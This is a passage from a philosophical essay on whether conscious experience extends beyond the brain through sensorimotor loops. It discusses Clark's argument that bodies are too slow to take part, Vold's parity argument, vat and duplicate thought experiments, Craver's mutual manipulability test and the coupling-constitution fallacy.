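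For the same reason, hemispherotomy doesn't refute neural sufficiency, the claim that the right kind of brain activity is enough for an experience. The slow waves suggest that the isolated hemisphere no longer has that kind of activity. To challenge the claim, an enactivist would need a case in which cortical activity stayed as it is in waking life but the experience disappeared. Such a case is hard to find, and nobody can report whether experience has disappeared from a disconnected hemisphere.

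Colombo and colleagues suggest sending a magnetic pulse into the isolated cortex and recording how complex its response is, a method that can detect consciousness in some people even when slow waves are strong. They also suggest testing patients whose smell fibres survived, to see whether the hemisphere responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. Such a hemisphere would receive smells without being able to sniff, turn towards them or move away. A different response to familiar odours would show that its earlier training still affects how it processes its input, though it could respond differently without experiencing any smell.

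## Whether loops through body and world are fast enough to be part of experience

Cutting a sensorimotor loop usually also changes the brain's activity. Some enactivists argue that if the brain activity an experience requires never occurs naturally without the loop, there is no good reason to treat the activity alone as the experience and the loop as merely its cause. Clark considers this the most promising argument for the extended conscious mind, but he rejects it, mainly because bodies are slow.

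### Wine on the tongue

The argument starts from *continuous reciprocal causation*, in which two or more things keep changing one another. For example, when two people carry a sofa down a winding staircase, each pushes and tilts in response to what she feels through the sofa, which depends on how the other has just responded to her. We could measure the force each applies, but we couldn't find out what one contributes by removing the other. Enactivists think a perceiver's brain, body and surroundings are often related like this, and Clark calls the relation dynamic entanglement.

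The argument also depends on time. Noë compares an experience to a dance or a game, which can't happen in an instant. Clark's earlier answer was that a process could take time and still happen entirely in the head. But some experiences may need a sequence of neural activity that occurs only during a certain kind of interaction with the world. Clark calls this sequence a temporal signature. Noë gives the example of sipping wine, and concludes that if rolling the liquid across the tongue is the only biologically possible way to produce exactly that flavour, then the liquid, the tongue and the rolling are all part of the experience's physical basis.

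In full, the argument is:

1. An experience depends on neural activity going through a particular sequence.
2. In nature, the brain goes through this sequence only while it interacts with the body and the world in a particular way.
3. During the interaction, brain, body and world affect one another so continuously that nobody can separate out the brain's contribution.
4. So the interaction is part of what the experience consists in.

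The second premise is about what can happen in nature, so a critic can't refute it by imagining a duplicate brain that goes through the sequence by a freak accident. But enactivists have given little evidence for it. Rolling wine round the mouth warms it and releases vapour, which reaches the smell receptors from the back of the mouth. As far as anyone knows, a device that delivered the same liquid and vapour in the same order would produce the same flavour in a person who kept her tongue still.

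Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A shadow puppeteer makes a rabbit on a wall with her hands, watches it, and moves a finger when one of its ears droops. Her hands and the shadow affect each other continuously, and perhaps no other hands could make exactly that rabbit. Her hands are still part of the performance and not of the shadow. An enactivist can say that an experience is more like the performance, but the premises are compatible with either comparison. Clark himself doesn't think it is clear whether the rolling is part of the wine drinker's experience or a cause of it, and he expects a stalemate without further evidence.

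### A robot that changes its own rhythm

Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, used a simulated robot to investigate how coupling to the world changes a brain's dynamics. The robot's "brain" consists of two oscillators, which could stand for a sensory and a motor area of the cortex. The model describes them by a single number, the *phase difference* φ, which is how far one oscillator is ahead of the other in its cycle. Its equation comes from a 1985 model of how people coordinate rhythmic movements of their two hands, by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz:

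dφ/dt = Δω + I − a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ.

Here Δω is the difference between the oscillators' natural frequencies, *a* and *b* describe how strongly they affect each other, and *I* is the sensory input. The robot is round, with a motor on each side and one sensor. It moves on a flat surface with a stimulus, such as light, that is strongest at one point. The sensor measures only how quickly the light's intensity changes, and its output is that rate multiplied by a sensitivity *s*. The right motor's speed is proportional to cos φ and the left motor's to cos(φ + c), where φ is the phase difference between the oscillators. The robot's task is to reach the brightest point and stay near it.

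With the researchers' settings (Δω = 1, a = 5, b = 1, c = 5), we can calculate that the controller settles at a phase difference of about 0.11 radians when it has no input. The right motor then runs at about 99 per cent of its top speed and the left at 39 per cent, so the robot drives in a circle. If we connect the sensor, the input rises and falls as the robot circles towards the light and away from it. The phase difference then varies, which changes the robot's path. At low sensitivities, the robot travels in loops.

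Aguilera and colleagues compared this robot with two controllers, one that had no input and one that passively received input from a moving robot. They report that only the active robot showed a *neurodynamic signature*, a pattern of neural dynamics that goes with a particular behaviour, and that the same input did not produce it in the passive controller.

The model is good evidence that researchers can't deduce how a brain behaves in the world by studying it in isolation. It also seems to support the argument's second premise, but it doesn't show that a neural sequence needs a live loop. As with Buhrmann and colleagues' agent on its circular track, a controller that starts in the same state and receives a recording of the same input goes through the same sequence. Any remaining difference must lie elsewhere, such as in how the whole system would respond to a disturbance. The loop's effect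 on φ fits the driving role.

### The body as a filter

Clark tries to break the stalemate with an idea from the philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith. Bodies have mass, so they respond sluggishly to fast signals from the brain. Eliasmith compares the body to a *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. A wall filters a neighbour's music in the same way, so we hear the bass better than the cymbals.

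The simplest filter of this kind reduces the amplitude of a signal to the fraction

gain = 1/√(1 + (f/fc)²),

where *f* is the signal's frequency and *fc* is the filter's cutoff frequency. Suppose that a limb has a cutoff of 5 Hz, or five cycles per second. A signal at 1 Hz keeps 98 per cent of its amplitude, and one at 3 Hz keeps 86 per cent. For a signal at 40 Hz, f/fc is 8 and the gain is 1/√65, so only about 12 per cent of the amplitude is left. The figures are illustrative, and real limbs are more complicated than this formula.

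Clark combines this with the hypothesis that experience consists in precisely timed coordination between neurons. When someone sees a red ball rolling, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and motion. On some theories, the brain binds these features together by making the groups fire in synchrony, to within about a millisecond. If experience consists in coordination this precise, Clark argues, only the nervous system is fast enough to take part in it. Muscles and the things they move can only influence it from outside. This would give critics a principled reason to treat the rest of the loop as merely a cause of experience, even if the brain could never go through the sequence without it.

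Eliasmith's point about mass concerns only signals going out from the brain. Clark extends it to signals coming in from the environment, but light reaches the eye without moving anything heavy. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers withdrew his earlier suggestion that people's connection to the world has too little bandwidth for consciousness, partly because vision brings in an enormous amount of information. Clark can correctly reply that a loop is only as fast as its slowest part, and this is enough for his argument because it is about the whole loop.

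A more serious difficulty is that slow signals can control fast synchrony. In the robot, the input changes the phase difference between the oscillators. Even if each oscillator went through 40 cycles a second, the phase difference could change gradually over a second or more. The body would then need to transmit only slow changes, which pass through the filter almost unweakened. The body can therefore affect millisecond coordination continuously without carrying any fast signals. Clark can call this driving, but the filter alone doesn't justify that description. He also has to assume that the experience consists in the synchrony and not in the slower process that controls it.

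### Does experience need millisecond timing?

Clark made his conclusion conditional on theories of fast coordination being correct, and these had been influential for years. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that synchronised firing at around 40 Hz might be the basis of visual awareness, but by 2003 they no longer thought that such firing was sufficient for it. Clark also mentions the possibility that synchrony goes with attention, which then lets information into consciousness. He takes this from two studies. *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* (Vold, 2015) lists their titles, according to which neural synchrony "does not represent texture segregation" and "does not correlate with motion coherence" in a visual area. Both negative results concern tasks in which the brain has to group visual features, which is what synchrony was supposed to help it do.

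Later evidence has weakened the hypothesis further. In 2015 Dora Hermes and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes on the visual cortex of human patients. Striped patterns produced strong rhythms between 30 and 80 Hz, but many natural images didn't, although people can see and recognise them. The researchers concluded that these rhythms are not necessary for seeing. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large test of two leading theories of consciousness. One of them, integrated information theory, predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this lasting synchrony. Synchrony may still help brain areas to communicate, but arguments about where experience takes place can no longer safely rely on it.

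Clark could rely on the weaker claim that experience requires rapid exchanges between brain areas, whether or not those areas fire in synchrony. These exchanges take tens of milliseconds, which is faster than most loops through the muscles. But on some theories, the process that makes information conscious takes much longer than a single exchange. Supporters of global workspace theory often say the broadcast across the cortex happens about 300 milliseconds after an image appears. People move their eyes about three times a second, so on this timescale the difference in speed between brain and body is too small to settle the question.

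### Slow parts of a process

Even a large difference in speed may not matter. Vold points out that the parts of a mechanical watch move at very different speeds and still work together, as long as each does its job at the right time. A heartbeat similarly combines channels in the cell membranes that open within a millisecond with a contraction that lasts hundreds of times longer. Clark accepts this for reasoning. He thinks slow hand gestures and fast neural activity can form a single process of working something out.

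But speed does matter when the process is itself fast, because a slow part of a system may not be part of its fast processes. An arm is too slow to be part of an experience that consists in neurons firing within a millisecond of one another, but its slowness doesn't exclude it if the experience consists in something that lasts a second or two. Clark's argument therefore depends on what experience consists in, which is what he and the enactivists disagree about.

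Pepper (2014) similarly objects in *Pushing the Boundaries of Consciousness and Cognition* that fast neural processing may be necessary for every experience without being all that any experience consists in. A critic would have to show what this processing does that makes the rest of the loop unnecessary. Pepper also draws on Clark's view of gestures. Clark counts gesturing as part of thinking because the thinker produces something that feeds back and helps her think. But when she turns her head to get a better view, she also produces input that helps her perceive. In *Do Sensorimotor Dynamics Extend the Conscious Mind?* (2014), Pepper concludes that Clark can't consistently accept extended cognition and reject extended consciousness. This goes too far, because Clark could count the head movement as part of the information processing involved in perceiving while still placing the experience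 in the brain. But he would need a reason other than speed for drawing the line there.

In *Perception as a closed-loop convergence process* (2016), Ehud Ahissar and Eldad Assa propose a theory that would make the body's slowness less of a problem. They suggest that the brain, the moving sense organ and the object form a closed loop, and that perceiving the object is the process by which this loop *converges*, or approaches a steady state. Neuroscientists often describe perception instead as a chain from the sense organ to somewhere in the brain. To illustrate convergence with invented figures, suppose a rat sweeps its whiskers across a post ten times a second, and each sweep brings the loop halfway to its steady state. After four sweeps, which take 0.4 seconds, only about 6 per cent of the original distance remains. A loop could therefore settle in under half a second without carrying any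 signal at 40 Hz.

If perception works like this, the muscles' slowness is no reason to exclude them from it. The theory is also easier to test than the argument about wine, because closed-loop and open-loop accounts make different predictions. But Ahissar and Assa are explaining how an animal perceives an object, and someone could accept their explanation and still hold that the experience consists in the neural part of the loop as it settles.

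Very brief images are a problem for any theory on which *all* seeing requires a loop through the scene. When a camera flash lights up a dark room for a thousandth of a second, people see the room, even though the light has gone before they can move their eyes. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether there was an animal in them. The participants were usually right, and their brain responses to the two kinds of photograph began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. People normally need about 200 milliseconds to start moving their eyes towards something new. A quick answer doesn't prove a rich experience, and the visual system goes on responding for a while after the light has gone, but no movement could have changed what the participants received from the photograph. An enactivist can accept that such glimpses depend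 on the brain alone, as she can with dreams, and claim that the loop is part of only longer looks. But she then has to explain why the experience gains a different kind of physical basis once the eyes move, when a longer look starts out like a glimpse.

### Extended consciousness by parity

Vold has another argument for extended consciousness, which starts from the case Clark and Chalmers made in 1998 for extending other mental states. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and always trusts what he finds there. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it should count as part of his belief about where a museum is. Their *parity principle* is that if we would count a process as part of someone's thinking if it happened in her head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

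Clark and Chalmers didn't apply this to conscious experience. Vold argues that they should have:

1. What makes something part of a conscious state is the role it plays.
2. Something outside the body can play the same role as a part of the brain that helps to make up a conscious state.
3. So something outside the body can be part of a conscious state.

Clark's claim about speed and bandwidth would count against the second premise, and Vold considers three interpretations of it. If he means that only neurons can exchange information quickly enough, computers are a counterexample. If he means that nothing else can exchange information with neurons quickly enough, she replies that the senses already keep experience up to date with the world. If he means that the brain lacks direct access to things outside it, she replies that glasses give no less direct access than the eye does. Her second reply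 shows only that the outside world can *cause* experience in real time, like the signal in Clark's television example.

To support the premise, Vold describes a device called the iCog. As someone's neurons fail, doctors replace them with chips in a small case behind her ear, connected to her brain by a wire. The case could instead contain living neurons, connected by a long nerve fibre, and then Clark couldn't object that its contents were too slow. If the replacements do everything the lost neurons did, it seems arbitrary to say that they can't support experience because they are outside the skull. Farkas (2019), in *Extended mental features*, calls this kind of extension fairly innocuous, since people on both sides of the debate can accept it. Chalmers agrees that the interesting cases are those where the mind extends through perception and action. The iCog replaces part of the brain and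 isn't connected through the senses or muscles, so it does nothing to show that a sensorimotor loop can be part of experience.

Clark and Chalmers also gave an example that does involve such a loop. Players of the video game Tetris rotate falling blocks on the screen to see whether they fit. This loop through finger and screen is faster than imagining the turn. According to figures they took from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, choosing and making a quarter-turn with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, while imagining it takes about 1,000. Farkas points out that the player is conscious of the blocks, so if parity makes the screen part of her thinking, it seems to make the screen part of a conscious process too. Clark can't avoid this by saying that parity applies only to stored beliefs, where speed doesn't matter. Farkas recommends that he stop counting Tetris as a case of extension and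 say that the screen only causes the player's experience. This would make his view consistent, but he would lose one of the original examples of an extended mind.

The first premise of Vold's argument is the weaker one. It relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Wheeler (2015), in *Extended Consciousness*, explains that functionalism has most difficulty explaining what an experience is like. Critics imagine systems that do everything a person does but feel nothing, and if such systems are possible, playing the right role isn't enough for experience. But Wheeler, following Hurley, also asks why anyone should be sure that only neurons could realise the feel of an experience when nobody understands how neurons do it. This is a good reason not to assume that only neurons could, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from dreams and brain stimulation,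 which came from observation rather than from that assumption.

### Information that is directly available

After giving up the appeal to bandwidth, Chalmers offered a different explanation of why consciousness doesn't extend through perception and action. He thinks information is conscious when it is directly available for *global control*, meaning a person can use it straight away in reasoning, speaking and acting. Information in certain visual areas of the brain is directly available. Information in a tomato has to travel to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the systems that control what the person does. It is available only indirectly, so on this account the tomato can't be part of the vehicle.

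A stored belief only has to be available to consciousness, which then makes it available for control. Otto can make what is in his notebook available to consciousness by looking at the page, so perception can help constitute a belief. A conscious state has to be available for control without such a step. This difference explains better than speed does why Clark and Chalmers could extend beliefs but not experiences into the world. It also answers Vold's remark about glasses. Glasses may give access to the world as directly as eyes do, but the control systems have more direct access to what is already in the brain than to anything perceived through either.

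The argument has two weaknesses. Directness comes in degrees, since even information in the visual cortex has to travel to reach the control systems, so Chalmers needs a reason to draw the line between the senses and the brain. He also describes information as travelling inwards from the object, whereas enactivists say that control itself runs through the loop. When a person steadies a tray of drinks, the tilt of the tray affects her hands and her hands affect the tilt, so it isn't obvious that the tray comes before control rather than being part of it. Chalmers could answer that her brain still has to register the tilt before she can reason or talk about it. He doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive. He says that people who already doubt extended consciousness, because they see no plausible cases, can use direct availability to explain why there are none.

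Clark adds in a footnote that his conclusion holds only for ordinary people "circa 2009", because fast connections between brains and machines might one day extend the physical basis of experience. Most such connections would resemble the iCog and extend the brain without a sensorimotor loop. A robot arm controlled by an implant would complete a loop, but its mass would still filter out fast signals. A virtual object would test Clark's argument best because it has no mass. If a person moved it through one implant and felt it respond through another, the loop could be as fast as the electronics allowed. Clark's reason for excluding the loop would no longer apply, but we would still have to ask whether the object was part of the person's experience or only caused it.

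## Tests for telling a part of experience from a cause of it

Even if a virtual object responded as fast as neurons do, we would still need a way to tell whether it was part of a person's experience or only a cause of it. Philosophers have proposed several tests. Some compare the person with an imagined double, others use a formal criterion to separate parts from causes, and one reply to Clark starts from what the word "experience" means.

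### A double with no past

Clark thinks the best test of the extended conscious mind is to imagine a duplicate. Suppose a woman is walking round a tomato while, somewhere else, particles form an exact duplicate of her nervous system by a quantum accident. For that moment, the duplicate has the same neural state *x* and parameters *θ*. If it shares her experience, neither the tomato nor the walk is part of that experience. Training wouldn't be strictly necessary either, because the duplicate has the settings that training normally produces but has never learned anything.

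Noë says the duplicate would have no experience. He regards experience as skilful probing, which takes time, so nothing that exists only for a moment can have an experience. If the duplicate later had experiences, they would come from its interaction with its surroundings, and he sees little reason to expect them to be like the original's unless the surroundings were alike too.

Clark replies that experience could take time in three ways without involving anything outside the brain. Neural activity might need time to build up to a threshold, in which case the accident could produce the built-up activity all at once. The activity might also have to last for a while, or go through a certain sequence. In those two cases, we only need to imagine a bigger accident that produces the whole course of neural activity *X* over a second or two.

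Block would say that the longer-lived duplicate shares the woman's experience, and Noë would say that it doesn't, each because of what he already thinks experience consists in. Clark and Chalmers had more success applying this kind of comparison to beliefs. If someone takes away Otto's notebook and leaves his brain alone, Otto can no longer find the museum, which anyone can observe. But a duplicate with the same *X* would send the same commands to whatever speech muscles it had, and would describe a tomato whether or not it was experiencing one.

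The same difficulty affects the experiment that seemed necessary to separate driving from constituting, in which someone cuts the loop while keeping *X* on course. The person's reports depend on *X*, so they would stay the same whichever side was right. The experiment could show that *X* is enough for her to say and do what she normally does. To conclude that *X* is also enough for the experience, we would have to assume that an experience can't disappear without affecting what the person says or does. This assumption is reasonable, but an enactivist who believes the loop contributes something of its own might reject it.

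### What a vat would have to do

Philosophers have long imagined a brain kept alive in a vat, with a computer that reads its outgoing signals and sends back the input a body in a world would have supplied. If such a brain would have ordinary experiences, it seems the body and the world can't be part of them.

Clark agrees with this conclusion but rejects the argument. He imagines a damaged brain that has lost area MT, a part of the visual cortex that people need to see motion. People with damage there see a series of still scenes. If this brain were put in a vat that supplied whatever MT normally contributes, it would presumably see motion again. But it would be absurd to conclude that MT plays no part in how other people see motion. In an extreme version, the vat does the work of a whole brain except for one neuron, and nobody would say that thought and experience consist in the activity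 of that neuron.

If the vat supplies less than a body and world would, the test is unfair to the enactivist. If it supplies everything they would, it may be replacing the things whose role is in dispute. The critic could object that the vat replacing MT takes over some of the brain's processing, whereas an ordinary vat only supplies input to a complete brain. But this objection assumes that nothing outside the brain is part of the relevant processing, which the enactivist denies. The thought experiment may show that an experience doesn't require flesh or real tomatoes, but it doesn't show that the experience could occur without something that played the same role.

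Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, use the same case to argue for enactivism. They ask what engineers would have to build. The brain needs a protective casing, a fluid to carry away waste, and something like blood, with a pump to move it and equipment to restore its oxygen, glucose and salts. When a group of neurons becomes more active, blood flow there has to increase almost at once, and much of this activity comes from the brain itself, not outside stimulation. The engineers therefore can't run the vat on a fixed schedule and must build it so that it and the brain regulate each other.

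Supplying sensory input is even harder. A device would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the brain's commands to the eyes. The engineers couldn't store the right input for everything the brain might do next, because there would be far too many possibilities. A recording of someone else's input wouldn't work for long either. The brain is noisy, and small differences in its state can grow quickly, so two brains that receive the same input will soon be doing different things. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain would need real sense organs that it could control. They call a vat with all this equipment a surrogate body, because it would keep itself going and control its own interactions with the world.

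Thompson and Cosmelli call this the *null hypothesis*, which anyone who thinks the brain is enough has to refute. That would require showing that we can "unplug" neural processes from the body and plug them into something else. Thompson and Cosmelli are mainly concerned with *creature consciousness*, which is being conscious at all, rather than having a particular experience. They point out that when neuroscientists find activity that goes with seeing a face, their participants are already awake and aware. Such activity distinguishes one experience from another but may not be enough to make a creature conscious. The deep brain structures that help keep people conscious also regulate the body, and many signals run in both directions between them and the body.

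The engineering usefully corrects the usual story, but it shows what a brain needs, and a process can need things that aren't part of it. In a large data centre, the cooling system responds continuously to the heat of the processors, and the processors slow down when the cooling can't keep up. Neither could run for long without the other, but nobody thinks the cooling system does the calculations. Thompson and Cosmelli could reply that the body does more than keep neurons alive. They mention that immune cells and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, together influence mood, emotion and pain. That still leaves open whether these influences are part of experience or only cause it.

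Thompson and Cosmelli accept Hurley's point that two people with the same brain states might always have the same experiences, even if brain and body were so entangled that nobody could explain those experiences by the brain alone. Their argument is about explanation, so it leaves open whether the right brain activity is enough for experience.

They go further in discussing Block's claim that a brain formed by chance, with no body, would have an experience if it were in the right state. They doubt that such a brain is physically possible, and they compare it to a stomach outside a body, which isn't digesting even if it goes through all the usual motions. The comparison illustrates their view but doesn't support it, because everyone agrees that digestion involves food, while the two sides disagree about whether experience involves a world in the same way. And even if the body is necessary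 for consciousness, the pump and the blood don't form a *sensorimotor* loop, and a paralysed patient still has both.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

Neuroscientists often have to distinguish the working parts of a mechanism from whatever happens to be nearby. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test based on how they do this. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his formulation of it. Let Ψ be the activity of a whole, such as a mouse finding its way through a maze, and let Φ be something that a part of the whole is doing. Φ is a component of Ψ if two conditions hold:

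- An experimenter can change Ψ by intervening on Φ.
- An experimenter can change Φ by intervening on Ψ.

Craver called this *mutual manipulability*. If neither kind of intervention works, Φ is not a component.

Let Ψ be a woman's seeing a painting and Φ her eye movements. The first condition holds because the painting fades if its image stays still on her retina. To test the second, the experimenter can change what she is looking for. In the 1960s the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus reported that viewers of a painting of a family moved their eyes along one path when asked to judge the ages of the people in it and along another when asked to judge the family's wealth. Eye movements therefore seem to pass the test, and an enactivist might conclude that they are part of seeing.

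But so does the woman's heartbeat. She stops seeing within seconds if her heart stops, and her heart speeds up if the painting frightens her. Most people would call a beating heart a background condition for seeing, like the oxygen in the room. According to Baumgartner and Casini, Craver wanted his test to exclude background conditions. He argued, for example, that increased blood flow isn't part of the mechanism of a mental task, because a person can still perform the task if an experimenter prevents the increase. But she can't perform it if the experimenter cuts off the blood altogether, so the test's result depends on how drastic the intervention is.

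A defender of the test could require the effects to be specific. If the woman's eyes turn by a few degrees, she sees a different face sharply, whereas stopping her heart ends all her experiences. This requirement would count the eye movements as part of her experience and exclude the heart. But suppose the gallery is dark and a guide points a torch at whatever the woman asks about. If he moves the torch, she sees a different face, and if she becomes interested in a different face, she asks about it and he moves the torch. His arm passes the test just as her eye muscles do, though most people would say it only helps to cause what she sees.

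The torch example shows why the test can't settle this dispute. Craver expected influence in both directions to be a sign of constitution, because a cause affects its effect but not the reverse. In a loop, however, causes run in both directions, so any loop that drives the brain will pass the test. The test also applies only to things that are already inside the whole in space and time, and the dispute is about whether eye movements are inside an experience.

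Baumgartner and Casini describe a more technical problem. Craver required experimenters to change the whole in a way that affects the part only through the whole. But nobody can change a whole without changing some of its parts, so an intervention on the whole always affects its parts directly as well. When Yarbus asked people questions about the painting, for instance, the questions reached their ears and changed their neural activity, which moved their eyes. The effect on their eyes didn't come through a change to their seeing as a whole.

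Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied to such criticisms in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021). They argue that a component is something that lies causally between the conditions that start a process and those that end it. Baumgartner and Casini set out the experiments that would identify one. Blocking the component should change or prevent the usual end, stimulating it should bring the end about, and starting the process normally should activate it, within much the same range as in the other two experiments. Several philosophers have used this version to argue about extended minds. One of them concludes that a wearable display and the holograms it produces are components of how its users predict protein structures.

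Passing the new test is evidence that something is a component, but failing it doesn't show that it isn't. Removing one kidney may not affect the concentration of someone's blood, because the other kidney compensates, yet both are components of the process that regulates it. A critic therefore can't use the test to exclude eye movements from seeing. An enactivist can't easily use it to include them either, because the result depends on where seeing starts and ends. Eye movements fall between the start and end points if seeing starts with a painting on the wall and ends with a description of it, but not if it starts with a signal leaving the retina and ends with activity in the cortex. Researchers have to choose these points before doing the experiments, and for experience this choice largely determines the answer.

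### Does feedback make one system out of two?

In 2014 the philosopher Orestis Palermos argued that two things form a single system when continuous feedback connects them. He said that their relationship produces properties that neither has separately. He added that we can't divide the system in two by listing what each part receives from the other, because what a part receives already depends on what it did a moment before. He concluded that if the feedback helps a person to think or perceive, her mind extends into that system.

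A small invented example shows what is right about this. Let *x* be the activity of a very simple brain and *y* the state of its surroundings, and suppose that

dx/dt = −x − ky and dy/dt = −y + kx.

If *k* is zero, the two have no effect on each other, and each simply dies away. If *k* is 2π, and we start with x = 1 and y = 0, the solution is

x(t) = e^(−t) cos 2πt.

The brain's activity now oscillates once per unit of time as it dies away. Neither part would do this alone, so the rhythm is a property of the coupled pair.

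But, as with the simulated agents described earlier, a recording of *y* would take the same brain through exactly the same activity from the same starting state. The two cases differ only if something disturbs the brain. If we push *x* up by a small amount *d* at the start, the extra activity in the coupled pair oscillates as it fades, following d·e^(−t) cos 2πt, whereas with the recording it fades as d·e^(−t) without oscillating. Palermos is right that we would miss a fact about the pair if we studied only the brain. To show that experience extends beyond the brain, he would also need to show that experience depends on this fact and not just on how *x* changes over time.

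Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call the missing step the *coupling-constitution fallacy*. Their best-known example is the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. The bending switches the air conditioning on and off, which changes the temperature, which bends the strip again. The strip and the room are tightly coupled, but the bending happens only in the strip. The example is useful because it involves the kind of feedback loop that interests Palermos. He could reply that the whole system *keeps the room at a steady temperature*. Both descriptions are correct. We know that bending belongs to the strip and regulation to the system because we already know what bending and regulation are, but we don't have comparable knowledge about experience.

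Like Block's objection, the charge of fallacy can show that an argument fails, but not that its conclusion is false. Adams and Aizawa add that nerves process information very differently from muscles. Clark replies that they would also have to explain which difference matters and why, since otherwise they are assuming that only nerves count. He believes his and Chalmers's argument for extended beliefs avoids the fallacy because it relies on how the notebook guides Otto's behaviour, not merely on the fact that Otto interacts with it.

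In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher (2012) also deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy. They think cognition spreads across a coupled system only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its activity means. A person who mistakes a plastic tomato for a real one can withdraw her claim, but it's hard to see how she and the tomato could withdraw it together. However, their condition is about cognition, and a baby may have experiences long before she can take responsibility for anything.

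Loughlin (2013), in *Sketch this*, uses one of Clark's own examples against him. An artist draws a few lines, looks at them, and draws more in response to what she sees. Loughlin argues that if the sketchpad is part of her thinking, as Clark has suggested, it can also be part of her conscious experience. Clark then needs to explain why it could be part of her thinking but not her experience. However, neither claim will persuade someone who believes the sketchpad only helps the artist think.

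### Constitution over time

In 2015 Michael Kirchhoff questioned whether all constitution works as the charge of fallacy assumes. Philosophers often explain constitution with examples like a statue and its clay. At any moment the clay is enough for there to be a statue, and neither causes the other, whereas causes usually come before their effects. If all constitution is like this, a loop that takes time to run looks like a series of causes and can't constitute anything. Kirchhoff replied that the parts of a process occur one after another and earlier parts help bring about later ones, so the same event can be both a cause of what follows and a part of the whole.

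He seems to be right about processes. In a relay race, the first runner's leg leads to the second runner's, and both are parts of the race. So a critic can't exclude eye movements from an experience just because they cause what happens next in the brain. But this doesn't show that the movements are part of the experience. The neurons in the visual cortex also act one after another, so Clark can agree that an experience is constituted over time and still say that all its parts are neural.

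Kirchhoff's proposal that earlier events can be parts of a present process seems compatible with the distinction between training and constituting. To be part of a process, an earlier event has to belong to that same process, and being an important cause of it isn't enough. In the relay race, the runners' training made them fast and taught them to pass the baton, but it isn't an early part of the race. This suggests that the woman's years of handling tomatoes can affect what she experiences when she sees one now without being part of that experience.

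This line is harder to draw when the training is recent. If someone watches a waterfall for a minute and then looks at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. Watching the water changed the viewer's visual system and led directly to what she sees now, but the falling water doesn't seem to be part of her experience of the rocks. A duplicate of her formed just as she turned to the rocks would presumably see them drift too. A melody is a more difficult case, because its last note sounds like an ending only to someone who has heard the rest. An enactivist could say that the earlier notes belong to one long experience of the melody, whereas a critic would say that they left traces in the listener's brain. Kirchhoff's account allows both descriptions.

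To count past training as part of an experience, a sensorimotor theorist would have to treat a person's whole history of perceiving as one process. The person's experience of the tomato would then have parts from her childhood, and so would all her other experiences. The theory could no longer explain what makes seeing a tomato different from seeing a lemon, which was one of the aims of sensorimotor theorists. They would do better to claim only that the turns of the loop *during* an experience are part of it, and to treat earlier turns as training.

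### Seeing as a relation

Dave Ward (2012) replied that Clark had misunderstood what enactivists were trying to do. Clark treated enactivism as the hypothesis that the mechanisms of experience happen to include parts of the environment. Ward starts with the *personal* level, where we describe what people do and undergo, rather than the *subpersonal* level of the mechanisms that make this possible. At the personal level, he says, an experience is a relationship between a perceiver and her environment. What goes on inside her doesn't determine whether this relationship holds, so he concludes that the mechanisms underlying the experience must include something outside her. Thompson and Cosmelli similarly complain that Clark treats perceiving as an internal state, when enactivists think of it as interacting with the world.

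Some enactivists conclude instead that a relation isn't located anywhere and so can't extend into the world either. Wheeler replies that when one car tows another, the towing is a relation between two cars and a rope, but it takes place on a road, and we can say where its machinery is. He therefore accepts that Ward's argument could in principle show that experience extends.

But Wheeler finds that Ward's argument faces a dilemma much like the one Loughlin found in sensorimotor mastery. In an example of Dennett's, a viewer is in a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. If the viewer has to actually interact with the wall to see a wall of Marilyns, the machinery of her experience does extend beyond her, but then she couldn't see the wall while she kept still. If she only needs to be *ready* to look around, her readiness could be entirely in her brain. An enactivist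 could avoid the dilemma by saying that light reaches her eyes even when she keeps still, and that this counts as a relationship with the wall. But a relationship that only requires incoming light isn't a sensorimotor loop.

Ward's argument also moves too quickly from the claim that experience involves a relation to an object to the claim that the object is part of the experience. Sunburn is relational, since a burn from a lamp isn't sunburn even if it looks exactly the same. Yet the sun is a *cause* of the burn, not part of what is wrong with the skin. By contrast, when one car tows another, both cars are part of what is going on. Even if we agree that seeing a tomato requires a relation to a tomato, we still need to know whether seeing is more like towing or more like sunburn.

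In *Dreaming the whole cat*, Clark takes Ward to be claiming that if our concept of experience already involves the world, the enactivist conclusion is inescapable. Clark offers an alternative based on the brain's generative model. On this view, someone who sees a cat and someone who dreams of one can have experiences of the same basic kind, but input from a real cat constrains only the first person's model. Ward can reply that the dreamer only *seems* to see a cat, and that seeming to see is a different kind of state from seeing. Ordinary language allows this, since nobody would say that the dreamer had seen a cat. But enactivists set out to explain what experience is like for the person, and the two states can apparently be very similar in that respect. Ward needs a reason to think that what it is like to see a cat, and not just whether we should call it seeing, depends on a relationship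 with the cat.

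## Whether sensorimotor skill is enough or a living body is needed

Even if seeing a cat consists partly in a relationship with the cat, many similar relationships seem to involve no experience. A missile that turns to follow an aircraft forms a sensorimotor loop with it, but hardly anyone thinks the missile sees the aircraft. Enactivists who believe loops can constitute experience therefore have to explain which ones do.

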